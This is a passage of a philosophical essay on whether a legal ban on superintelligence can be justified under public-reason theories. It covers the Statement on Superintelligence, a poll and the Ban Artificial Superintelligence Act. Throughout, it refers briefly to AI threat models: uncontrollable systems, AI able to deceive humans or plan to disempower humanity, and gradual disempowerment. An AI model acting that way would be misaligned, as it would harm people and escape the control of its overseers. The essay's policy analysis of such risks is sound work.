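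They have a point about how people use the word "dignity." Governments on both sides of the United Nations cloning debate could appeal to human dignity because nobody had to say what it meant. An official who bans something and says only that it is "contrary to dignity" hasn't given citizens the argument for that conclusion.

But the history of the word "dignity" doesn't determine what it means now. Germany's constitution protects dignity, and German atheists rely on that protection too. A fairer test is whether we need God to explain what dignity protects in each case. In the case of mass surveillance, it protects people's freedom to speak and meet without fear, and in the case of social scoring, their equal standing before officials, and we can explain both without theology.

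The premise about work is a harder case. Leo and Hawley both connect work with dignity, and Hawley says that paying a man to do nothing deepens his problem. Haggstrom finds Leo's treatment superficial because Leo never properly asks whether society should still be organized around wage labour once machines can do the work. If Leo's defenders reply that God made human beings to work, Haggstrom has no reason to accept that. But Rawls thought that people without meaningful work tend to lose their self-respect and their sense of belonging to society, and he wanted government to act as an employer of last resort. Haggstrom can argue with that claim, for example by pointing to retired people who seem happy.

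## The Statement on Superintelligence: one demand, many reasons

Benanti has signed the same demand as Stuart Russell, a computer scientist whose stated reason is the risk of human extinction. The Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns on AI risk, wrote the Statement on Superintelligence and launched it in October 2025. The signatories call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, to be lifted only once scientists broadly agree that developers will build it "safely and controllably" and there is "strong public buy-in".

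Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported the statement's launch on 22 October 2025. The Future of Life Institute had already counted more than 15,000 signatures that day, and the Center for AI Safety later put the number above 50,000. The institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), is dated 27 March 2026 on the website, which can't be the launch date.

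The signatories include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, and five Nobel laureates. Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's strategist, and Susan Rice, once Barack Obama's national security adviser, also signed. Besides Benanti, the religious signatories include two American evangelical leaders, Johnnie Moore and Walter Kim. The sentence they signed gives no reasons, sets no penalties, and leaves open who would decide whether the conditions had been met.

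### Why four of them signed

Bengio's reasons closely match the two conditions. He wants scientists to learn how to design systems that are "fundamentally incapable of harming people", whether through a flaw in the system or deliberate misuse, and he wants the public to have a much stronger say. He also talks about advancing safely *toward* superintelligence, so he seems to regard the prohibition as temporary.

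Russell says the proposal is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense". In his view, it only requires adequate safety measures for a technology that its own developers say could well cause human extinction. Another signatory, writing in Asia Times, calls the same sentence an "unequivocal call for a global ban". Russell has a point, because drug regulators also prohibit every medicine that hasn't passed its trials, and nobody calls that a ban on medicine. But his description leaves out the condition of public buy-in, which drug regulators don't impose on new medicines.

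Moore calls superintelligence "unacceptably dangerous and immoral" and also unnecessary, since people can build AI tools that cure diseases without it. He doesn't explain "immoral", but he had just been talking about control, so he probably means that it is wrong to expose people to machines nobody can control. That objection would disappear once somebody could control them, whereas an objection to superintelligence in itself would remain even after both conditions had been met. Kim also worries about control. He opposes a race to build superintelligence "without clear and morally informed parameters", and hopes AI will relieve suffering.

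Neither Moore nor Kim mentions God in these remarks, but the next day in Rome both signed a joint statement by Christian and Jewish leaders that did. According to Christian Daily's *'AI must remain under human control,' say Christian and Jewish leaders*, the leaders said that all people are formed in the image of their Creator and can "co-create with the Divine", and warned against worshipping AI. Yet their demand was almost the same as the secular one, that nobody should develop superintelligence until people agree that it is safe, controllable and wanted by the broader public.

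### What the poll asked

The Future of Life Institute released a poll along with the Statement. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports on this online survey of 2,000 American adults, conducted between 29 September and 5 October 2025 with a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points. Respondents first received a description of "superhuman AI", which said that supporters expect "enormous benefits" and critics warn of "extreme risks". The description defined superhuman AI as AI that significantly exceeds the best human performance at virtually all cognitive tasks. This is a higher bar than the Statement's, which requires superintelligence to outperform people only at "most" such tasks.

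The press release says that 64% of Americans think nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. But that figure includes the 30% who said nobody should *ever* develop it. Only about 34% chose something like the Statement's position, and the question they answered was about safety, not public buy-in.

The other two headline figures also need care. The 73% supported "slow, heavily regulated" development of advanced AI, which is different from prohibiting it. According to the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), the 5% wanted development "as quickly as possible". Max Tegmark, the institute's president, concluded that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". His 95% includes people who weren't sure and people who would let companies develop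 it through normal business processes. Those people and the 5% together made up 16% of the sample.

Survey respondents rated six risks of superhuman AI, including loss of control, concentrated power and human extinction. None of the six was religious, so we can't tell how many of the 30% think God forbids superhuman AI.

### The convergence view

Rawls would look for a reason for the prohibition that all reasonable citizens could accept. On the convergence view, whose best-known defenders are Gerald Gaus and Kevin Vallier, it is enough if each citizen has a good reason of her own, even if no two citizens have the same one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Justification* states the underlying principle that a coercive law is justified to a group of people if and only if each member has sufficient reason to endorse it.

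The encyclopedia compares this to trade. If you have apples and want bananas, and I have bananas and want apples, we each have a reason to swap, and neither of us needs to share or even know the other's reason.

Billingham's *Convergence Justifications Within Political Liberalism* gives the example of a law that provides an income for the long-term unemployed. A libertarian might support it because private property would otherwise leave these people worse off than they would be if nobody owned anything. A follower of Rawls might support it because it helps the worst off, and a Christian because the Bible tells people to help the poor. All three can endorse the law without agreeing about property, justice or God.

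Gaus and Vallier still require a reason to be intelligible, meaning that other people can see how it follows from the citizen's own beliefs and values. In another of Billingham's examples, Deborah doesn't accept the authority of the Torah, but she can see that Charles's Jewish faith gives him a reason not to eat pork.

The theory also corrects for simple mistakes. It is based on what a citizen would have reason to accept after a respectable amount of good reasoning, with information she could easily have found. Someone today who thinks the sun goes round the earth would lose that belief, but Charles would keep his faith.

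A reason is *sufficient* if nothing else the citizen believes overrides it. On Gaus's account, which Billingham adopts, she only has to prefer the law to having no law on the subject. She needn't think it's the best possible law, because no law would ever pass if everyone had to think that.

A *defeater* is a reason that makes a law worse than no law at all from a citizen's point of view. It can come from any of her beliefs, including religious ones. Boettcher points out in *Coercion and the Subject Matter of Public Justification* that a law is unjustified if even one qualified citizen has a defeater for it.

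This view requires much less restraint from religious citizens than Rawls's did. Billingham thinks they are free to support a law for purely religious reasons, because other citizens may have their own reasons to accept it. The secular campaigner who tells a congregation that Genesis supports her bill could also be acting properly. She would act wrongly only if she knew that the bill couldn't be justified to some citizens.

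### Why it is easier to block a law than to pass one

The convergence view helps religious citizens much more if they oppose a ban on superintelligence than if they want one. Imagine a country with 100 citizens, 60 of whom believe that God forbids superintelligence. Their belief may give those 60 a sufficient reason to support a ban, but it gives the other 40 no reason, so each of them needs a different one. Suppose one citizen believes God has called her to build a mind greater than her own. If that belief is intelligible and outweighs everything else she cares about, the ban isn't justified to her, and so it fails.

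Gaus and Vallier accept this asymmetry deliberately. Billingham explains the reasoning with a citizen called Erica, who thinks a law is just by ordinary political standards but has a decisive religious reason to reject it. She claims only that others haven't justified the law to her, and she isn't trying to impose her religion on anyone. The 60 believers, by contrast, want to use prison to stop people who don't share their faith.

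This explanation treats having no ban as the neutral starting point, which is disputed when superintelligence might kill people who never agreed to the risk.

### Four groups and three options

The following example shows how the test works, using invented groups and rankings. The conditional ban is the one in the Statement, and the permanent ban has no conditions for lifting it.

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
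|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-minded secular citizens | Conditional ban | Permanent ban | No ban |
| Religious objectors | Permanent ban | Conditional ban | No ban |
| Cautious optimists | Conditional ban | No ban | Permanent ban |
| Religious transhumanists | No ban | Conditional ban | Permanent ban |

The safety-minded citizens would like the benefits of superintelligence eventually, but would give them up forever to avoid a catastrophe. The religious objectors think God forbids superintelligence and will accept a conditional ban as better than nothing. The cautious optimists will wait for proof of safety, but would rather take the risk than lose the technology permanently. The religious transhumanists believe that God wants people to overcome sickness and death with the help of superintelligence, and that people will die because of delay.

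A law passes if every group prefers it to no ban. The permanent ban fails because the optimists and the transhumanists both rank it below no ban. Three of the four groups prefer the conditional ban to no ban, but it also fails because the transhumanists don't. It would fail even if transhumanists were only one citizen in a thousand. If the groups were equal in size and voted, the conditional ban would beat either the permanent ban or no ban by three to one.

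If we exclude the transhumanists, the conditional ban passes, but the optimists still block the permanent one. Excluding only the religious objectors changes nothing, because they weren't blocking either ban. Both bans pass only if we exclude the transhumanists and the optimists.

Excluding a group just because it is inconvenient would be cheating. A theorist might say that the transhumanists are unreasonable because they would risk other people's lives to do what they think God wants. That is a serious charge, but it depends on how large the danger is, which people dispute. A theorist who excludes them for imposing their faith on others should also scrutinize the religious objectors, who would send the engineer to prison because of their own faith.

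Idealising the transhumanists is less drastic than excluding them. Suppose they oppose the conditional ban only because they think companies already know how to control a superintelligence. If easily available evidence shows otherwise, idealising them corrects the mistake. They might then prefer the conditional ban to no ban, because a catastrophe would end the work they think God wants. If so, the ban would pass with all four groups included. But if they oppose the ban because they believe God will protect the work from disaster, better information about AI wouldn't change that belief, and the defeater would remain.

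A stricter religious objector could also block the conditional ban. During the cloning debate, some opponents of embryo research preferred no law to one that banned only cloning for birth. Similarly, a believer might prefer no ban to a conditional one because he thinks a conditional ban gives the state's permission to a future sin. The conditional ban would then fail even without the transhumanists, and he would be no closer to the stronger ban he wants.

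Rawls could reach a different result from the same rankings, because he doesn't require each citizen to prefer the law to no law. If the transhumanists, as free and equal citizens, could reasonably accept the argument from loss of control, the conditional ban can be legitimate even though they vote against it.

### Can you sincerely offer a reason you think is false?

Jonathan Quong, who defends shared reasons, objects that a convergence justification is insincere. Suppose a secular citizen supports a ban because she thinks superintelligence is dangerous, and her religious neighbour supports it only because he thinks God forbids superintelligence. She doesn't believe in God, so she thinks his only reason is false. Quong argues that she must then think he isn't justified in endorsing the ban. If she tells him the ban is justified to him anyway, she is saying something she doesn't believe and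 taking advantage of what she regards as his mistake.

Billingham replies that a person can be justified in believing something false. Aristotle was justified in thinking that the sun went round the earth, given the evidence he had. Likewise, the secular citizen can sincerely say that her neighbour's other beliefs give him good reason to support the ban, without saying that God exists. Billingham still forbids outright manipulation. If the neighbour supported the ban only because he had read that a company had already put a human soul into a computer, and she knew the story was a hoax, she couldn't rely on his support to justify the law.

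This reply seems right about ordinary honesty, since we often recommend things to people for reasons that matter to them and not to us. But it assumes that people's reasons depend on what they already believe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the objection that this is a controversial philosophical position, the kind public reason was supposed to avoid.

The problem hardly arises between Bengio and Kim, because both fear machines that nobody can control and can sincerely offer each other that reason. It would arise between Bengio and someone who signed only because they believe God forbids superintelligence.

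### What happens when the reasons come apart

Critics also think that citizens need shared reasons after a law has passed. Stephen Macedo argues that laws without shared reasons are hard to interpret and apply. Suppose the conditional ban becomes law and a company claims that its new system meets the safety condition. A judge has to decide how much proof "safely" requires, and knowing the law's purpose would help. But some of its supporters wanted to prevent a catastrophe, while others hoped that the condition would never be met.

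Lori Watson and Christie Hartley add that shared reasons assure citizens that others are committed to the same project. When the conditions for lifting the ban are met, Bengio would presumably want to lift it, and the religious objectors would campaign to keep it. He might feel used. They could reply that they had never hidden their views and he had welcomed their signatures.

Billingham answers that people can share values and still disagree about a law. The engineer might agree that public safety and freedom of research both matter, but think the danger is too small to justify 20 years in prison. Quong would say that the ban can still be justified to her, because she accepts the values its supporters cite and disagrees only about their weight. He calls this a *justificatory* disagreement. "God forbids it" leads to a *foundational* disagreement, because she and the believer have no common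 standard for settling the question. Billingham thinks this distinction doesn't help someone who has conclusive reason to reject the law. If the danger doesn't justify the prison term by her own standards, citing values she shares doesn't justify it to her.

Billingham takes the engineer's objection more seriously than Quong does. But his standard gives the same power to everyone else with a conclusive objection, and it is hard to see how a disputed criminal law could survive that. He thinks his view wouldn't lead to anarchy, because people would prefer the many benefits of law to having no law. That is plausible for traffic rules and contracts, but less so for a ban on superintelligence, which some people regard as the greatest benefit of all.

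Quong also objects that convergence gives citizens too little to discuss, since a law can be justified without anyone looking for common ground. Billingham replies that if people may appeal to any reason, they have cause to learn what their neighbours believe and argue with them about it. For example, religious transhumanists might listen to an argument that their own scriptures advise patience, but anyone making that argument would first have to learn something about those scriptures.

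### Why signatures and majorities aren't enough

On Rawls's view, a law needs a sufficient public reason, not a broad coalition, so the argument from loss of control would be as good or as bad if only ten people had signed the Statement. On the convergence view the coalition is relevant, because it shows that people with very different beliefs can have reasons for the same demand. But the signatories chose to sign, and the test also depends on everyone else. The 50,000 signatures don't show whether the engineer has any reason to accept a ban. They don't even show that the signatories would accept a particular law, since some might prefer no law to one with a 20-year sentence.

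A poll has the same problem, because 64% isn't everyone. It also records what people say they want, which may differ from what they have sufficient reason to accept. Someone who wants rapid development might change her mind after learning a few facts, and someone who supports a ban might have a poor reason for it. The convergence test also depends on how people compare each ban with no ban, which the poll didn't measure. The 30% who said "never" might not accept a conditional ban, and some of the 34% who would wait for proof of safety may prefer no ban to a permanent one.

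Better polling wouldn't remove the difficulty. Lister (2011) argues that reasonable people will disagree even about which laws pass the test. In *Convergence liberalism and the problem of disagreement*, Billingham discusses a dilemma that Steven Wall draws from such disagreement. If every citizen must also believe that a law is publicly justified, hardly any law will pass. If they needn't believe it, the state will impose laws on people who think those laws aren't publicly justified, which convergence theorists wanted to avoid.

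Majorities still have a proper role. For Rawls, a vote can settle the matter once citizens and officials have argued from public reasons. A convergence theorist can let voters choose among laws that everyone has reason to prefer to no law. In the invented example, though, the theorist could let voters choose between a conditional and a permanent ban only after excluding the two groups that would rather risk superintelligence than give it up permanently.

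## The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act under each test

The permanent ban in that example has a real counterpart in Congress. Sanders and Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September, and it is now Senate bill 5493. In *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, Cappelletti (2026) thought it unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress. It will lapse in January, when a new Congress begins. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), Casar now wants a "skinny bill" that deals only with AI that designs and builds better AI, which he thinks some Republicans might support.

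### What the bill would ban

The bill bans any system that meets either of its two definitions of superintelligence. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, reports that the first covers a system that exceeds human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks. This is slightly narrower than the summary Sanders and Casar published on 3 September, which also covered systems that only match people. The second definition covers any system that could plan to destroy or disempower humanity and then do it. The ban has no end date.

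The temporary pause covers systems that companies train with 10²⁵ or more computing operations. It would end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence is fully staffed and has set clear rules. After that, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI.

The bill also bars anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning a trait that "could lead to" superintelligence. It lists six, including the capacity to deceive humans, to help design weapons of mass destruction, and to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. Reason, a libertarian magazine that opposes the bill, points out that its sponsors have said today's models can already hack into computers and automate research to build smarter AI. By the sponsors' own account, then, the bill would outlaw systems that companies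 have already built. The criminal penalties apply to people who break the law recklessly as well as those who mean to. An engineer could therefore go to prison for building a good coding assistant and ignoring signs that it could speed up AI research, even if she never built anything smarter than a person.

The endorsements the sponsors released came from employees of AI companies and other experts. The same month, on 16 September, the US Catholic bishops announced a task force on AI, chaired by Bishop Oscar Cantú of San Jose. Christian (2026), in *US bishops form new task force over AI concerns*, reports that they were talking to lawmakers as well as technology companies, and Centers (2026), in *They met top tech experts behind closed doors*, describes them as urging Congress to act. But urging Congress to act on AI doesn't commit the bishops to this bill.

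### Testing the sponsors' reasons

Sanders and Casar argue for the ban by citing the dangers of superintelligence. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that Sanders fears a catastrophe on the scale of Chernobyl or a global pandemic, and a threat to democratic institutions and the financial system. Casar says superintelligence could put Americans' "security, freedom, and lives" at risk. They compare the 20-year sentence to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

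These are the right sort of reasons for Rawls, but he would also ask whether they are sufficient for this law. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) quotes Sanders as wanting to ban "an artificial mind smarter than any human" that can also operate beyond human control. The bill's first definition leaves out the condition about control. It would therefore ban a system that outdid people at most tasks but always obeyed its operators, and loss of control can't be the reason for banning such a system.

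The sponsors could reply that nobody can tell in advance which systems will obey, so the law has to go by capability. That is a fair reply, since speed limits also apply to drivers who could safely go faster. But a legislator who bans a capability as a rough sign of danger should be willing to change the rule when somebody finds a better sign, and this bill makes the rough sign permanent.

The sponsors' cleverest argument relies on the companies' own promises. Senator Bernie Sanders's office points out that Meta and OpenAI said they would stop development if their technology outgrew their ability to operate it safely, and that Anthropic made a similar commitment in 2023. A company can hardly call a rule unreasonable after promising to follow it. But the promises applied only until adequate safeguards were in place, so they support the pause but not the permanent ban.

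The sponsors give reasons that every citizen can follow, as Habermas's rule for parliaments requires. His rule doesn't test whether those reasons are strong enough for a permanent ban, which he leaves to debate and a vote.

Audi's principle of secular rationale would require an adequate secular reason for the permanent ban, much as Rawls requires a sufficient public one. Audi's principle of secular motivation would also count against a devout senator who thinks the danger justifies the bill but wouldn't have been motivated to vote for it without Genesis.

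On the convergence view, the bill probably fails. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who asked the Senate for an AI agency in 2023, is much like the cautious optimists in the invented example. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026) accepts that a pause of several years may be necessary. But he opposes this bill, partly because he thinks a permanent ban in the United States alone would guarantee that the country falls behind. If he prefers no law to this one, and still would after reasoning well, he has a defeater. ITIF (2026), a technology think tank, gives other citizens a possible defeater by arguing that more capable AI could bring medical breakthroughs and lower costs for families. Even one of the bill's supporters, the Google DeepMind engineer Swante Scholz, calls a ban a positive change only "for the foreseeable future".

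Part of the problem is that someone who wants the pause and the new department but can't accept a permanent ban has to take or leave the whole bill. Casar's skinny bill might do better, especially since he talks about restraining self-improving AI until people have better control of the situation, but religious transhumanists could still block it.

### The same bill with God in the preamble

Bills often open with findings, in which Congress explains why it is acting. The findings in the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which Sanders drafted in March, begin with warnings from experts and industry leaders about catastrophic consequences. A sceptic can look up those warnings and dispute them. Suppose the superintelligence bill opened instead with "Only God may create minds" and was otherwise unchanged.

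If Sanders and Casar still argued in Congress that superintelligence is dangerous, the extra sentence would matter less than one might expect. Rawls would let a senator say it in debate, because Congress would also hear political reasons for the ban. He would probably like it less in the statute, which is an act of all the citizens together, including the engineer. But the public reasons would justify as much of the law as they did without it. Habermas would want the sentence deleted. Audi would ask whether the people who wrote it would have supported the bill on safety grounds alone.

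The convergence verdict would hardly change, because it depends on citizens' reasons, not the ones legislators write into the bill. The sentence might also create new defeaters. An atheist might refuse to live under a law that professes belief in a creator, and so might a Christian or a Jew who thinks God made people his co-creators. The bill would gain little, since the religious objectors in the example already preferred a ban to no ban.

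If nobody in Congress had mentioned danger and the preamble had given the only reason for the ban, Rawls and Audi would reject the bill, and Habermas would block it until somebody translated that reason into secular language. On the convergence view, the law would still be justified to unbelievers if each of them had a good reason of her own to want it, such as fear of catastrophe, even though the legislators had talked only about God.

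| Test | Bill as introduced | God in the preamble, safety case kept | God as the only reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rawls | Good reasons for a pause, but "permanent" needs more | Much the same | Fails |
| Habermas | Passes the language rule | Passes once the sentence is gone | Fails without a translation |
| Audi | Needs an adequate secular reason for "permanent" | Same, and safety must also have moved the supporters | Fails |
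| Convergence | Fails if one qualified citizen has a defeater | Same, with perhaps more defeaters | Same again |

The preamble is also a poor match for the bill, because the preamble is about minds and the bill bans capabilities. The bill would ban a superintelligence with no inner life, even though it wouldn't be a mind in the sense many believers intend. It could also allow a conscious machine with the intelligence of a mouse, which would conflict with the preamble. A judge who used the preamble to settle an unclear case would have to decide whether a machine had a mind, and nobody knows how to do that.

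### Is a ban a fundamental question?

A supporter of the preamble can avoid Rawls's verdict only by arguing that the ban involves neither constitutional essentials nor basic justice. Legislators could then vote for it on theological grounds alone.

*Why Rawls Can't Support Liberal Neutrality* (Koppelman, 2017) collects passages that show how much Rawls left to ordinary politics. Once fundamental justice is secure, voters may devote large resources to grand projects in art and science because they choose to. They may also count the beauty of nature as a reason for a law. Freeman's example is a law that protects an endangered species of mole by stopping a farmer from sowing wheat on a prairie. The farmer may not care about moles, and the majority doesn't have to persuade him to. A believer could fairly ask why the majority may restrain a farmer to protect moles but may not restrain an engineer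 for religious reasons.

Whether the ban concerns a fundamental matter, in Rawls's sense, depends on what it would restrict. Rawls counted freedom of thought among the basic liberties, so a law against publishing papers about superintelligence would be a fundamental matter. A law against building superintelligence is different, just as a law against keeping smallpox at home differs from a law against writing about it. The ban on precursor traits comes closer to restricting inquiry, because scientists who study how AI systems deceive people need a deceptive system to study, and the bill would prohibit one.

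Rawls also treated free choice of occupation as a constitutional essential. The engineer loses very little of that freedom, since she can still write software for a living. The companies have an even weaker claim, because Rawls left owning the means of production off his list of basic liberties.

Security of the person is the strongest ground for calling the question fundamental. If Sanders is right, a superintelligence could kill people in large numbers or overthrow their government, and few matters are more basic than that. The twenty-year prison sentence is a weaker argument. It is a severe loss of liberty, but if prison alone were enough, almost every crime would be a constitutional question.

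Whether the question is fundamental depends on what superintelligence would do. If it's as dangerous as the sponsors fear, permitting it would endanger everyone's life and political liberty. If it's as useful as ITIF hopes, banning it could deprive sick people of cures and change the whole economy, which arguably makes the ban a matter of basic justice. The ban would be ordinary legislation, which believers would be free to decide on theological grounds, only if superintelligence turned out not to matter very much. They would then have the least reason to care about the result, and 20 years in prison would be an absurd penalty.

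Kent Greenawalt, among other critics, doubted that Rawls could separate constitutional essentials from ordinary political questions, arguing that views about the essentials also affect ordinary political arguments. Koppelman thinks public reason becomes less demanding as people move from abstract principles to particular laws, since nobody can make a vague right specific without relying on disputed values, including the value of religion. But he uses this to defend exempting religious people from some laws. Using religious reasons to justify imprisoning people would take another argument.

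### Can a public reason support "never"?

In American law, a permanent ban has no expiry date, but any later Congress can repeal it. Marcus dislikes even this kind of ban and prefers a proposal by Anthony Aguirre, under which developers could build more capable systems once they "demonstrate with high assurance to a capable independent authority" that they can control those systems. A regulator would then decide when the ban no longer applied.

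One can defend the bill's version on democratic grounds. If a company wants to build something that could overthrow governments, elected legislators should have to vote for it in public, where citizens can punish them for a bad decision. An agency is easier to lobby quietly. This defense also fits Sanders's view that the future of humanity belongs to the public, not to a few rich technologists. It is a good reason to make repeal the only way to lift the ban, but it doesn't show that repeal would always be wrong.

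Someone who wants superintelligence banned forever, whatever scientists learn, needs a stronger reason. One possible reason is that the risk can never fall to zero. If superintelligence, once built, had a 0.1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe each year, the chance would be about 10 percent over a century and about 63 percent over a thousand years. Even a small annual risk would then look unacceptable to anyone who cares about future generations. But this calculation assumes that people never get better at managing the risk. If the annual risk fell by a tenth every year, the total over all future time would be only about 1 percent. The argument depends on the risk being irreducible, which nobody has shown. Superintelligence might also lower other risks, such as pandemics.

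A second possible reason concerns citizens' bargaining power. Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that governments serve their citizens partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If machines did all that work, rulers would have less reason to listen to citizens, even if every machine behaved perfectly. This reason appeals to equal civic standing, which is a political value. But cheap AI that was merely as good as people at most jobs could do the same damage, so the argument is about how far to automate society, and a ban on superintelligence alone would come too late.

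The best public reason for "never" assumes that engineers have solved the control problem, so proof of control would strengthen it, even though that proof would end the safety argument. If a superintelligence did exactly what its owner said and could disempower everyone else, other people would keep their rights only as long as the owner allowed it. If President Trump was right when he said in September that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", then everyone else would lose, including most Americans.

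The argument applies to systems that meet the bill's second definition, and it could justify banning them permanently if no institution could be trusted with one. That condition is the argument's weak point. Democracies already let elected leaders control nuclear weapons, and voters still remove them. A superintelligence would be harder to share safely, because it could help a leader win elections, silence opponents or do without an army. But somebody might design a system that needs the agreement of many independent bodies before it acts. Until then, the argument supports a ban with a very demanding condition for lifting it.

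Even if this reason justified a permanent ban, it would not justify the first definition, which covers systems that outperform people at most tasks but couldn't disempower anyone. Sanders and Casar would have a stronger case if they limited the permanent ban to the second definition.

### Does permission need a justification too?

So far the burden of justification has fallen on people who want a ban. But an engineer who builds a superintelligence exposes about eight billion people to a risk they never accepted. Even a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing everyone equals, on average, eight million deaths. Those people might want a justification for allowing her to build it.

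Permitting superintelligence also relies on the state's force. If a frightened neighbour walked into the data centre and switched the machine off, the police would arrest him. The American legal scholar Robert Hale argued in 1923 that the state's force stands behind every property right. A ban would change whom the state threatens, from the neighbour to the engineer. Reuben Binns's *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason* (2018) makes the related argument that organizations owe public reasons to the people their automated systems judge. A company that builds a superintelligence might affect people much more than one that uses software to reject loan applications.

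Defenders of the convergence view reply with a presumption of liberty. Gaus thinks people have to justify interfering with others, but don't have to justify simply acting. Without such a rule, people would need everybody's permission to open a mosque, publish a novel or start a business, since all of these affect strangers. Religious minorities would probably suffer first. Rawls also accepted a general presumption against restricting conduct without sufficient reason, but he gave special priority only to particular basic liberties.

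This is a convincing defence of mosques and novels but much less convincing for superintelligence, because exposing somebody to a serious risk of death already interferes with her. Even the libertarian Robert Nozick thought people could forbid an epileptic to drive if they compensated him for the inconvenience. By similar reasoning, a state could ban superintelligence and compensate the engineer for her lost career, which would cost very little compared with what companies spend on AI. We also can't use the presumption to decide who is interfering with whom until we know roughly how large the risk is, and people disagree about that.

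If a ban and permission both need a justification that every citizen has reason to accept, the convergence view may give no answer. The transhumanists would block the ban and the safety-minded citizens would block permission, but one of the two has to happen. Andrew Lister has suggested applying public justification to the *reasons* for a decision rather than to coercion. Citizens would set aside any reason that some of them could reasonably reject, then decide on the reasons that remained. Doing nothing would have no special advantage. This seems the better approach, since both choices could do enormous harm.

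### When the builders have a creed

Lister's approach also excludes some of the builders' reasons. *Building God, Fearing Doom* (Woodward, 2026) describes parts of Silicon Valley where people see AI as a vision of salvation and of a future beyond the human. In *Life 3.0* (2017), Max Tegmark recalls Google co-founder Larry Page arguing that digital life is the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution. People with such views may be a minority. *Silicon Valley has more pro-human allies than you think* (Camosy, 2026) says transhumanism has some followers in Silicon Valley but finds that many employees of the AI laboratories share the Catholic Church's view of humanity.

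A view like Page's is a comprehensive doctrine, so a senator who opposed the ban on the grounds that humanity has a duty to create its successors would fail Rawls's test, and so would one who supported it on the grounds that only God may create minds.

Page was a private citizen and, like a bishop, could act on his beliefs without violating the duty of civility. But a company acting on this doctrine could endanger everyone else, while a bishop who preaches against superintelligence endangers nobody. Both the builder and the theocrat would make other people suffer greatly for a belief they don't share.

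But opponents can argue against the ban without relying on this creed. Around 60 million people die every year, many of them from diseases that better science might cure, so a long delay could also lead to deaths. A Catholic who thinks transhumanism is idolatrous can accept that reason. Casar seems to accept it too, since he spoke of AI's potential for medical breakthroughs when he presented his bill. Legislators then have to compare two public reasons, the lives superintelligence might save and the lives it might end, with poor evidence about both.

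Some transhumanists are religious and might ask for an exemption from the ban. Koppelman notes a partial precedent in the National Prohibition Act of 1919, which let churches continue to use wine in their sacraments. But communion wine is dangerous to hardly anyone, and to no one outside the congregation, whereas a congregation that built a superintelligence would put everyone on the planet at risk.
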